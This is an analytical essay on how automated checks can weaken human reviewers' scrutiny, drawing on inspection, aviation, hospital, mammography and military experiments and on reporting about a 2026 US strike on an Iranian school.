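A force that receives ten times as many nominations may not carry out ten times as many attacks. If it is short of aircraft or munitions, it might use the longer list to choose better targets. If it attacked a tenth of those approved, without favouring the wrong or the sound ones, it would hit 3.6 wrong targets on average. The added risk comes from striking more targets, so it depends on what the force does with the time it saves. But even a force that strikes no more than before has to review a longer list, and unless it appoints more approvers, they will have less time for each file.

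### Three reasons for a low catch rate

A low k may mean that approvers put in less effort because the target has passed the automated checks. But the errors that reach them may also be harder to spot, or may come from a source that misleads both them and the software.

An approver's catch rate can fall without any loss of effort if the errors that reach them are harder to spot. Suppose that 10 of the 20 wrong targets are easy to spot and 10 are hard. An approver working alone catches 9 of the easy ones and 3 of the hard ones, or 60 percent overall. Software then stops all the easy errors and 6 of the hard ones. An approver who reads as carefully as before catches 30 percent of the 4 hard errors left, half their earlier rate, only because the software has removed the errors they were good at finding.

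Suppose that 4 of the 10 hard errors come from outdated records that the target folders repeat. The approver alone catches none of these and half of the other 6. If the software stops those 6 but passes the other 4, k is zero, and reading the folders more carefully won't raise it. Even so, 4 wrong targets get through instead of 8.

| Reason for the low catch rate | Would closer reading of the folder help? | Would hiding the pass help? |
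|---|---|---|
| Less effort | Yes | Yes |
| Harder errors | Somewhat | No |
| Errors shared with the software | No, the approver needs another source | No |

To isolate the effect of effort, a researcher can give two groups of people the same errors that the software missed and show only one group the software's result. If that group catches fewer errors, the difficulty of the errors can't explain the difference.

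### Inspecting after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in*, made this comparison with 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. The others received images with red marks around defects. The researchers told them that a robot arm had inspected the images first and marked the defects it found, and that they should look for any it had missed. In fact the robot analysed nothing, and the researchers chose where to put the marks. The marks covered all 72 defects in the first three blocks of 80 images, but only 19 of the 24 in the last block.

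Students working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five unmarked defects, while students working after the robot found 3.30. The five were not unusually hard to find, since students working alone found 85 percent of them, compared with about 80 percent of all defects. Unless the difference arose by chance, the robot's involvement must explain it.

The students did not appear to be slacking. Each image was blurry except for a small window that followed the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each image, took about the same time, and rated their own effort, performance and sense of responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who checked images after the robot kept searching as usual but took in less of what they saw. An approver could similarly open every photograph, spend the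 usual time on it, and sincerely report a full review.

The robot still improved the joint result. In the last block, its 19 marks and the students' 3.30 extra finds add up to about 22 of the 24 defects, assuming the students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone found about 19 per block. In the model's terms, c was 0.79, k was 0.66 and h was about 0.80. The human check therefore weakened only moderately, while the share of missed defects fell from about 20 to 7 percent.

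The evidence for the drop is thin because it rests on five defects and a small group of students. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a value above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cymek and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags alone or with a partner, and working with a robot did not measurably change their performance. On the other hand, students in a laboratory may expect someone to evaluate their work, which tends to keep effort up.

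Psychologists call a drop in effort on a shared task social loafing. One explanation is that people try less hard when nobody can tell their contribution from the group's, or when a capable partner makes it seem unnecessary. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues extend the idea to people who follow a machine's recommendation because they are reluctant to analyse it. Loafing could explain the result of the robot experiment, but the students may simply not have expected an unmarked defect after 72 correctly marked ones, and people tend to miss what they do not expect.

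### Adding a second person

Analysts, reviewers and lawyers handle a target file, and so does software. The case for adding people, like the case for adding programs, rests on multiplying miss rates. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the example of an inspector who catches 70 percent of faults. Two such inspectors would catch 91 percent between them and three would catch 97.3 percent, if each worked independently.

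Adding a second person to watch the same automated system may not catch more of its errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in *Automation bias and errors* (2000) that crews of two were as likely as individuals to miss events that an automated aid failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Skitka's report to NASA describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 48 pairs and 48 individuals did a simulated flight task. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to solve.

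Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 percent. If two people each missed 31 percent independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time, but the pairs did no better than people working alone. The co-pilot had sums to do and no buttons, and so was a weaker check than a second person doing the full job. But a lawyer or staff officer who sits beside the approver with other work to finish is in much the same position.

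Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) suggests that how well people check when they share the task depends partly on how they expect others to judge their work. Participants cross-checked an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only a team score made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and together the two found no more than one person did. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as well as people working alone, and pairs then outperformed individuals.

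People who check one after another, as reviewers of a target file usually do, perform better in experiments. In Cymek's two 2024 experiments, participants searched noisy images for a letter E that rarely appeared. In the first experiment, the second inspector did not see the first inspector's marks. Two inspectors together found 71 percent of the letters, compared with 40 percent for people working alone. Two independent inspectors of that ability should find about 64 percent, so there was no sign that working in pairs reduced effort.

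In the other experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from a partner. The researchers had scripted the marks to be correct for three blocks and then stop, which left nine targets unmarked in the last block. On average, second inspectors found 3.05 of the nine and people working alone found 3.21, a difference well within chance. First inspectors, who knew that someone would see their marks, found 4.00. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image and first inspectors spent 8.9, but the two together still found 6.06 of the nine.

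These results count against the claim that a visible earlier check necessarily ruins a later one. Other experiments that Cymek reviews found larger losses. In a simulated chemical plant, people who saw the ratings of a highly reliable colleague did substantially less checking themselves, without putting more effort into their other work, though the two checkers together still caught more than one person alone. In a study of document checking, second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Together, the results suggest that a good first check can weaken the second without cancelling its benefit, and that competing work may make the loss worse.

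Hospitals use sequential checks of this kind for medicines. In principle, one nurse works out a dose and a second works it out again. The podcast The Safety of Work describes a looser, confirmatory version, in which a nurse states the drug and the dose and asks a colleague to agree. The second nurse hears the answer before doing any work, so the check can easily become polite agreement. An approver is in a similar position when briefed that a target is a communications centre and has passed every check.

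The direct evidence from nursing is weak. Cymek cites interview studies in which double-checking doses carried risks of reduced personal responsibility, neglect under time pressure and deference to authority. Such interviews can show how a check fails but not how many errors it catches. In mammography, where researchers can count missed cancers, some studies found a small gain from a second reader, while others found no difference or a gain outweighed by extra false alarms.

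McMullan (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed research from high-consequence industries outside healthcare. The few studies available did not demonstrate that two people detect more errors than one, but they did not rule it out either. A force can't assume the 91 percent in Cymek's example just because two officers have signed a file.

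### An overdose that passed every layer

In 2013 a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a patient named Pablo Garcia 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a physician at the university, centred his book *The Digital Doctor* on the case. In an interview with UCSF (2015), he called the setting "completely wired" and said the hospital had been waiting for digital systems to fix such errors.

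The mistake began with the order. According to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a review of the causes found that the electronic ordering program was too complex and that staff suffered from alert fatigue. The order went through a satellite pharmacy that was too busy and prone to distractions, and the pharmacists there did not stop it.

According to Rough Type, a robot then collected the 38½ tablets, put them on about half a dozen plastic rings and sent them to the patient's floor. The robot worked as designed, which was to deliver what the order specified. The bar code on each package can confirm that the contents match the order, but not that the order is right, so the robot could not catch an error in the order itself. The hospital's chief executive had called the robot a first step towards eliminating the potential for human error when it was introduced.

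The last professional check was a nurse working on an unfamiliar floor, and the tablets filled half a cup. Wachter says in The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) that she remembered thinking the patient was a good kid for taking them all, then began to cry as she realised how that sounded. The patient swallowed the tablets, had a severe seizure some hours later and stopped breathing, but survived.

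The error was not hard to detect once it reached the nurse, because she could see the tablets herself and did not have to rely on the database. If her recollection is accurate, she noticed the quantity and found an innocent explanation for it. The approver who sees ambulances in the photograph and takes them for army vans makes a similar mistake. The review also mentions a hospital culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority and the computer, so she may have doubted her own judgement more than the order.

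The case shows how an error can pass several layers that each look like a check, but it can't show that fewer layers would have been safer. The nurse's unfamiliarity with the floor would have been a problem in a hospital without computers too, and Wachter contrasted the new system with an older way of ordering medicines that was also prone to error. People don't write books about the wrong doses that the same layers stopped, so we can't tell from this one failure what share of errors the layers catch.

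### Sagan's argument about redundancy

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, made a more general case against simply adding layers. It examined proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan accepted that leaders have understandable reasons to add protection after a disaster, including the need to show that they are acting. But he warned that extra guards could increase the risks they were meant to reduce, through common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

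In a common-mode error, one fault defeats several layers at once. A guard who works for the attackers can open a gate the others are protecting, so hiring more guards also increases the chance of hiring a traitor. Two targeting checks that read the same outdated database have a weaker version of this problem, because the second adds no protection but doesn't create new wrong targets. A check becomes dangerous if it can introduce errors, for example by automatically "correcting" a sound target's coordinates to those of the house next door. The model above leaves this out because it treats the 20 wrong targets as fixed. If a new program stopped one of them but moved the coordinates of two sound targets, the approver would receive more wrong targets than before.

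Social shirking is doing less because others share the responsibility. In the model it lowers k, and this outweighs the benefit of a new check only if that check stops few errors.

Overcompensation means an organisation takes greater risks because it feels safer. A commander who knows that every target passes five automated checks might accept older intelligence, shorten the briefing or ask for more targets a day. The tenfold increase in nominations is an example if the force allows it out of trust in the software. The force would then strike more wrong targets even if each person in the process were as careful as before.

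Sagan's article explains how redundancy can backfire but does not establish how often. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. Common-mode error made the system less secure, while shirking wasted effort and made the common-mode problem worse. Overcompensation did not cause the system to backfire. It does in the targeting example because the example assumes a very large increase in nominations. If nominations rose by less than about 2.2 times, some of the gain would remain. A simulation can test whether an argument is consistent, but the result depends on the numbers its author chooses.

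Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that Sagan's arguments prove only that planners need to think carefully about the size of a guard force. He said they do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit, and that Sagan acknowledged this. Bunn also thought that changes to a guard force could weaken guards' belief that they were valued members of a team, and he cited interviews as some evidence of such effects at American nuclear plants after 2001. But he did not conclude that these effects outweigh the protection. The same caution applies to target checks, since any weakening of the approver's own check should be weighed against the errors the software stops.

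### What the Swedish screening trial adds

The strongest evidence that software can take over part of a human check comes from MASAI, a trial of breast-cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, software gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

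The main measure was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | Software and one or two radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

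ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in earlier analyses, the software group needed 44 percent less reading work and screening detected 29 percent more cancers. The trial therefore detected more cancers with much less human checking.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result for interval cancers as a 12 percent reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers set out to show that the software group was no more than 20 percent worse, and they did. They acknowledged, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that the study was not powered to show that the software group was better. The evidence of improvement is firmer for the share of cancers caught, where the difference was unlikely to be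 due to chance.

MASAI is a serious objection to the inference that a weaker human check makes the whole process worse. Its results do not show whether radiologists looked less carefully at scans with a low risk score, but even if they did, the whole process performed at least as well. The arrangement worked even though cancers are rare in screening. Cymek puts them at 3 to 5 per 1,000 screening cases, which is close to the rate in the earlier invented example, where 4 of the 935 passed targets were wrong.

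Conditions in MASAI favoured the software more than those in target approval do. At least one radiologist read every scan, even those with a low risk score, and the software selected the scans most likely to contain a cancer for a second reading. On an approval screen, every cleared target has the same row of green marks, so the approver cannot tell from them which targets most need a second look. A closer equivalent to MASAI would be software that sorts targets by how likely they are to be wrong and sends the doubtful ones to a second reviewer.

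The radiologists also had a recent picture of what they were judging. They and the software could both miss a faint tumour, but neither relied on a database entry that might be ten years old. The researchers could also learn what the process had missed, because most women with an undetected cancer eventually develop symptoms and see a doctor. And they could compare the two arrangements in the population where hospitals would use them. A military force that buys a targeting check usually has only the developer's tests.

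Finally, the software did not increase the number of women to be screened. In an announcement quoted by AJMC, Gommers said the results could justify using AI to relieve radiologists, who could turn to other clinical tasks and perhaps shorten waiting times. A targeting staff might instead use the time saved to nominate more targets. If they nominated ten times as many, software as good as that in the earlier example would leave 40 wrong targets for the approver to find.

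## Experiments with military participants

Most of the experiments described so far tested students and medical staff, but people trained to make decisions about force might respond to software differently. Since 2022, researchers have run several experiments on military decisions, some with cadets, serving personnel or senior officers. These participants were often warier of AI than critics of targeting software assume. But the researchers gave them recommendations, labels or descriptions of a system, and apparently never told them that a target had passed an automated check.

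### Friend or enemy

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

Participants first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. In the ten test rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. The last five rounds were harder than the first five. After the participant's first answer, a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, gave its own identification. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training, and they randomized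 whether its advice was right. The participant then kept or changed the answer. In some rounds no advice arrived, and the first answer stood.

Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on a score that combined how much participants knew about AI, how familiar they were with it and how much they had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that the rate was 20 percent for people with the lowest score, peaked at 25 percent for those with a moderate score and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. They conclude that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits.

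A changed answer is a poor measure of over-trust because it counts the same whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than a coin toss, so many of them had good reason to defer to almost any adviser. A more informative measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one. Among participants who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50 percent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 percent for those with the most. People who knew more about AI seem to have been better at choosing which advice to follow.

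The study compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone as they learned, so its curve can't show that a short course on AI would make a wary approver overconfident.

### Cadets at West Point

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets in May 2025, and 236 took part for a tiny course bonus. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

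The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Changed a right answer to follow wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, by the researchers' count | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed the AI when its advice was wrong, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% |

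The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The last row covers only rounds with wrong advice and is adjusted for differences between the groups. On either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as the public.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but their count probably exaggerates this difference. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who gave the right answer, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would then count as having rejected correct advice. Since cadets were usually right in practice, many of their 229 "rejections" were probably cases like this.

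The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is a firmer result, but its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may have helped, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets scored higher on knowledge of AI, but once the researchers controlled for participants' group, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who followed wrong advice. The researchers tested for a steady rise or fall with AI background, so they could have missed a curved relationship like the one in the earlier study.

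The groups differed in other ways. Men made up 72 percent of the cadets and 43 percent of the public sample, which came from nine countries. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is reasonable for the task itself, but less so for people's willingness to believe an AI.

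The cadets were students, and most had probably never approved a target. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. Real consequences might make an approver more careful than the cadets were. But an approver may also work through files for hours alongside other duties, and in the flight experiments, people became worse at monitoring automation under those conditions.

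### The effect of a "tested" label

Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent when it was still undergoing testing. Whether the adviser was human or an AI made no reliable difference. The matched public hardly responded to the description at all, changing their answers in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of rounds. (A summary table in the paper gives a higher overall rate for cadets, 14 percent, without explaining the difference, so the ratio between the two conditions is more dependable than the rates themselves.)

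Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, since a tested system normally deserves more confidence than an untested one. In this experiment, however, the researchers chose right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. The cadets could not have known this, and it was sensible of them to believe the description. Still, the result means that a claim of prior testing can sway trained people even when it is unrelated to the accuracy of the advice they receive.

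Software that clears targets would normally come with some evidence of testing, such as an official certification or the share of errors it caught in the developer's trials. An approver who takes this evidence seriously would rely on the check more than one who ignores it, even if the tests left out errors such as outdated records. Training approvers to respond to such evidence therefore protects against over-trust only if the evidence covers the errors they are likely to meet.

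Participants in the larger 2022 survey who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether the algorithm had been tested. Those who trusted AI more than average changed their answers noticeably more often for the tested version. A label may therefore most influence the people already most inclined to use the software.

### Why wrong advice differs from a false pass

The aircraft task measures commission errors, but a false pass mainly leads to omission errors. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure omission errors, because participants had no chance to reconsider when no advice arrived. The researchers therefore could not tell whether an adviser's presence made people less likely to find their own mistakes.

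Some rounds came close to a false pass. If a participant mistook an enemy aircraft for a friendly one and the AI made the same mistake, the AI confirmed a wrong answer. The study seems to count keeping that answer as correctly rejecting wrong advice, because the researchers recorded only whether people switched. The cadets' low error rate therefore does not show how they handle false reassurance. The prescribing experiment is better evidence on that point, because the medical students missed far more dangerous medicines when the software was on but gave no warning.

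The participants also committed to an answer before they heard from the adviser, which may itself protect against over-trust. An approver who opens a file that already shows a pass has not yet formed an opinion to defend.

### Strike decisions by Israeli personnel

The published study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to its abstract, as quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust.

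Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than software, especially if the strike would cause heavy civilian harm. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for assuming that commanders will rubber-stamp what an AI recommends. He cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

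The result seriously challenges that assumption, and with so many military participants it deserves more weight than an analogy with prescribing. But it concerns whether people prefer a human or a machine as the source of a target, not how closely they examine the file. Someone may be reluctant to approve a strike that a machine recommended and still not open the photographs once a target has passed a check. The software may also only check a target that a human analyst has nominated. In that case, an approver who prefers human intelligence already has it, and a passed check only adds reassurance.

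The participants were wariest when they expected heavy civilian harm, but a check that wrongly passes a target can remove that expectation. If the no-strike search misses a school and the database lists the building as a barracks, the approver sees what appears to be an ordinary military target with few civilians nearby. Approvers might therefore be least wary when a failed check has hidden the danger to civilians.

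More detail made participants more willing to accept the software's information, and according to the abstract, explanatory features encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. That is plausible if the detail gave participants something to judge. A row of completed checks also adds detail, but it gives conclusions with little evidence, so it might raise confidence without improving judgement. The published summaries do not report a test of this.

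The abstract describes the participants only as military personnel, so perhaps few of them have approved targets. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page, probably describes the same work, which it calls an experimental survey with simulated decisions. People answering a survey about AI may be more sceptical than a staff officer who uses the same program every day and has seldom seen it fail.

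### Labels that Australian cadets ignored

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team. In 2024 each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object, such as a camera. The trainee could fire by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had boxes and labels like those object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

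Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the decisions. The task was hard enough that accurate labels could have prevented mistakes. In one set of clips, trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. With only 81 participants, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

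Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because the instructions warned that the labels could be wrong, or because people trust what they see more than an unfamiliar tool. The warning alone probably doesn't explain it, since the prescribing students were also warned and still relied on the software. The second explanation fits better, because the trainees could see the object in the stranger's hands, while the students had to click through to a drug reference to check a medicine.

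If people resist wrong labels because they can see the object for themselves, approvers should do so most easily when they have a clear, recent image. They would be less likely to catch a wrong result from the no-strike list, because nothing on the screen contradicts it.

### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the United States Army and Naval War Colleges. The armed forces choose future generals and admirals from among these colleges' students, so the participants were closer in rank to real approvers than the cadets were. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology in a large war and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilians killed. This method,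 called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature contributes to the rating.

On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust in AI was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. Trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest, in the thousands. Officers also trusted AI more if national or international rules governed it. One officer wrote that strike systems with no human to hold accountable should be more than 95 percent accurate.

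Lushenko argues that these answers contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically. The answers do show that senior officers hold conditional views about AI. But the officers were rating an imaginary system rather than making a decision about a target file, and stated trust can be a poor guide to behaviour. In the drone-monitoring experiment described earlier, trust did not account for how far people relied on a warning system when it was silent.

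Officers who prefer human control may trust targeting software because a person has to approve its output, but that person may approve a target because the software has cleared it. The officers' trust then rests on scrutiny that may not take place.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested how an automated clearance affects the people who approve targets. A military could have run one and kept the results secret.

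Such an experiment would need officers who hold approval authority or have recently held it. They would review realistic target folders over a day or more, with other work to do, and sign or return each one. Every folder on a wrong target would need some evidence of the error from a source other than the database, such as a photograph of ambulances outside a supposed barracks, so that a careful reader could find the mistake.

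Suppose there are 100 folders, five of them on wrong targets. The software stops two of the five and passes the other three. Two of those three are wrong because of outdated records, which the software can't detect, and the third has a kind of error the software usually catches. The researchers randomly assign officers to one of four versions.

| Version | Folders | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
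| Full list | All 100, five wrong | No mention of software |
| Hidden result | The 98 that passed, three wrong | No mention of software |
| Empty screen | The same 98 | A notice that the software is running, and no warnings |
| Explicit pass | The same 98 | A green mark on every folder |

Three groups of officers receive the same three errors. One group is not shown the software's result, one sees an empty screen, and one sees a green mark indicating an explicit pass. If officers who see the green mark catch fewer errors than those who see nothing about the software, the mark must be responsible, unless the difference is due to chance. Comparing the green mark with the empty screen would show whether an explicit pass causes officers to miss more errors than an empty screen does.

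The researchers would tell everyone who sees the software's output what the software checks and how well it performed in tests, including that it can't detect outdated records. This would help them distinguish over-trust from reasonable trust, because an officer who then stopped looking for outdated records would be relying on the software for something it doesn't check.

Comparing the explicit pass with the full list shows whether the whole process lets more errors through. If officers with the full list stop 60 percent of its five wrong targets, they approve two. Officers who see the green marks receive three wrong targets, so they must stop at least one, on average, for the process to do no worse. The researchers would also have to count the sound targets that officers return, since an officer who rejected every folder would catch every error.

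As in the prescribing experiment, the software could record which documents each officer opened and for how long. Asking officers afterwards what the photographs showed could help distinguish those who never noticed the ambulances from those who mistook them for army vans.

The main obstacle is recruiting enough officers. If each officer received only one wrong target that the software had missed, the researchers would need about 42 officers per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60 to 30 percent. That is roughly the fall seen among the prescribing students. Detecting a fall from 60 to 45 percent would take about 173 officers per version. Few armed forces could spare that many senior officers for a day.

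Adding more wrong targets to each officer's list would reduce the number of officers needed, but it would also make errors more common than in a real approval process and probably make the officers more alert. Junior officers would be easier to recruit, but they have less experience and do not carry the same responsibility.

A force could avoid some of these problems by testing approvers during exercises that its headquarters already hold. Officers would agree in advance that any exercise might contain a hidden test. Staff would then place one wrong target among the ordinary target folders, vary whether the approver saw that it had passed the automated check, and combine the results over several years. Unlike in a 12-minute survey, the approvers would work with their usual staff and deadlines, and their superiors would learn of any mistake.

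## Failures of approval in real operations

No published experiment has tested how a clearance affects approvers, so the nearest evidence comes from operations that went wrong. These cases can show whether over-trust fits the facts of a particular mistake, but not how often clearances mislead people. Over-trust fits only if a check cleared the target, someone involved in the approval relied on that clearance, and no other cause explains the mistake equally well.

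### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The provincial governor put the time at about 10:45 a.m., around an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The most detailed account so far is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg article carried by the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg anonymously that two Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds. They described an accumulation of small failures rather than one disastrous decision. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and in July President Trump said he doubted that anyone would ever be able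 to say what happened.

Published death tolls range from just over 150 to about 180. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 people, 120 of them children. The Bloomberg article gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. The Public's Radio gave an earlier figure of at least 165 civilians. Mentions of "nearly 200" dead seem to round up the Iranian total of 182.

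Amnesty's figures imply that 36 adults died, more than twice the 14 reported by Iranian state media, so an incomplete count alone doesn't explain the gap. The state media figure may leave out adults who weren't teachers, since The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief* reports that parents died too. All these counts put the total at 150 or more dead, and those that give a number for children put it at 120 or more.

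### A military label on a school building

The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base. The New York Times examined satellite images and found that a fence separating the building from the base went up between 2013 and 2016 (*U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, republished in Oman Observer, 2026). The watchtowers had gone, the building had three public entrances, and its walls were painted blue and pink. A commercial image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

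People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told the newspaper that the Defense Intelligence Agency's target code still labelled the school building as military when Central Command, the headquarters running the campaign, received it. Officers there used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates. They were supposed to check the agency's data and update anything old with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

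Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school sat on an active cruise missile site. Missiles on the same grounds would help explain why the force attacked the compound, but not why the record for this building described it as military.

The New York Times reported that an analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person. The analyst's 2019 remark was stored in a tool with no link to the targeting database and never reached commanders, according to people familiar with the investigation. The Los Angeles Times reported in June that staff reviewed the building several more times over the following years and that nobody updated the database.

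The reporting does not describe what those later reviewers looked at or what they were asked to decide, so it is unclear how many real chances there were to catch the mistake. If each reviewer started from the military label, the reviews were far less independent than their number suggests. Later reviewers may also have trusted the label because earlier ones had not changed it.

Old imagery is only part of the explanation. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used images last updated seven years earlier, which would date them to about 2019. The walls, entrances and playground were there by then. If the date is right, someone who looked closely at the images could have questioned the label, as the analyst did that year.

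### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that this left less time to finalise targets. Staff used Maven to do much of the work of preparing target lists in minutes. They entered the Minab site into the software under its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

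Striking a thousand targets in 24 hours averages one strike every 86 seconds, but that rate does not measure how long approvers spent on each target. Staff had prepared many of the targets well in advance, and public reporting has not established how long any approver spent on the Minab file.

The rush also affected the evidence. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, according to a CNN report summarised in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026). Analysts updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unverified. A few extra days might not have solved this. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, intelligence staff took more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand outdated targets there.

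Formal vetting could have caught the error, but it is still optional under American doctrine. One former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping this vetting for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether the command used the formal process, according to The Decoder.

Civilian-harm specialists did not review the Minab site. Their review had become routine in recent years but was never mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and planners chose not to involve the specialists in the operation. Bloomberg reports that nobody knows whether their usual checks, such as mapping the civilian surroundings, would have raised doubts.

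### Whether anything cleared the school

The case for over-trust rests on one claim by officials involved in the investigation, who said some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. These staff would have taken the absence of a warning as clearance, although the software may never have checked for such problems. It is unclear why they expected it to do so. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality, but that users of such tools often understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

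Palantir denies that finding such problems was its job and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Even if Palantir is right, the staff could still have over-trusted Maven.

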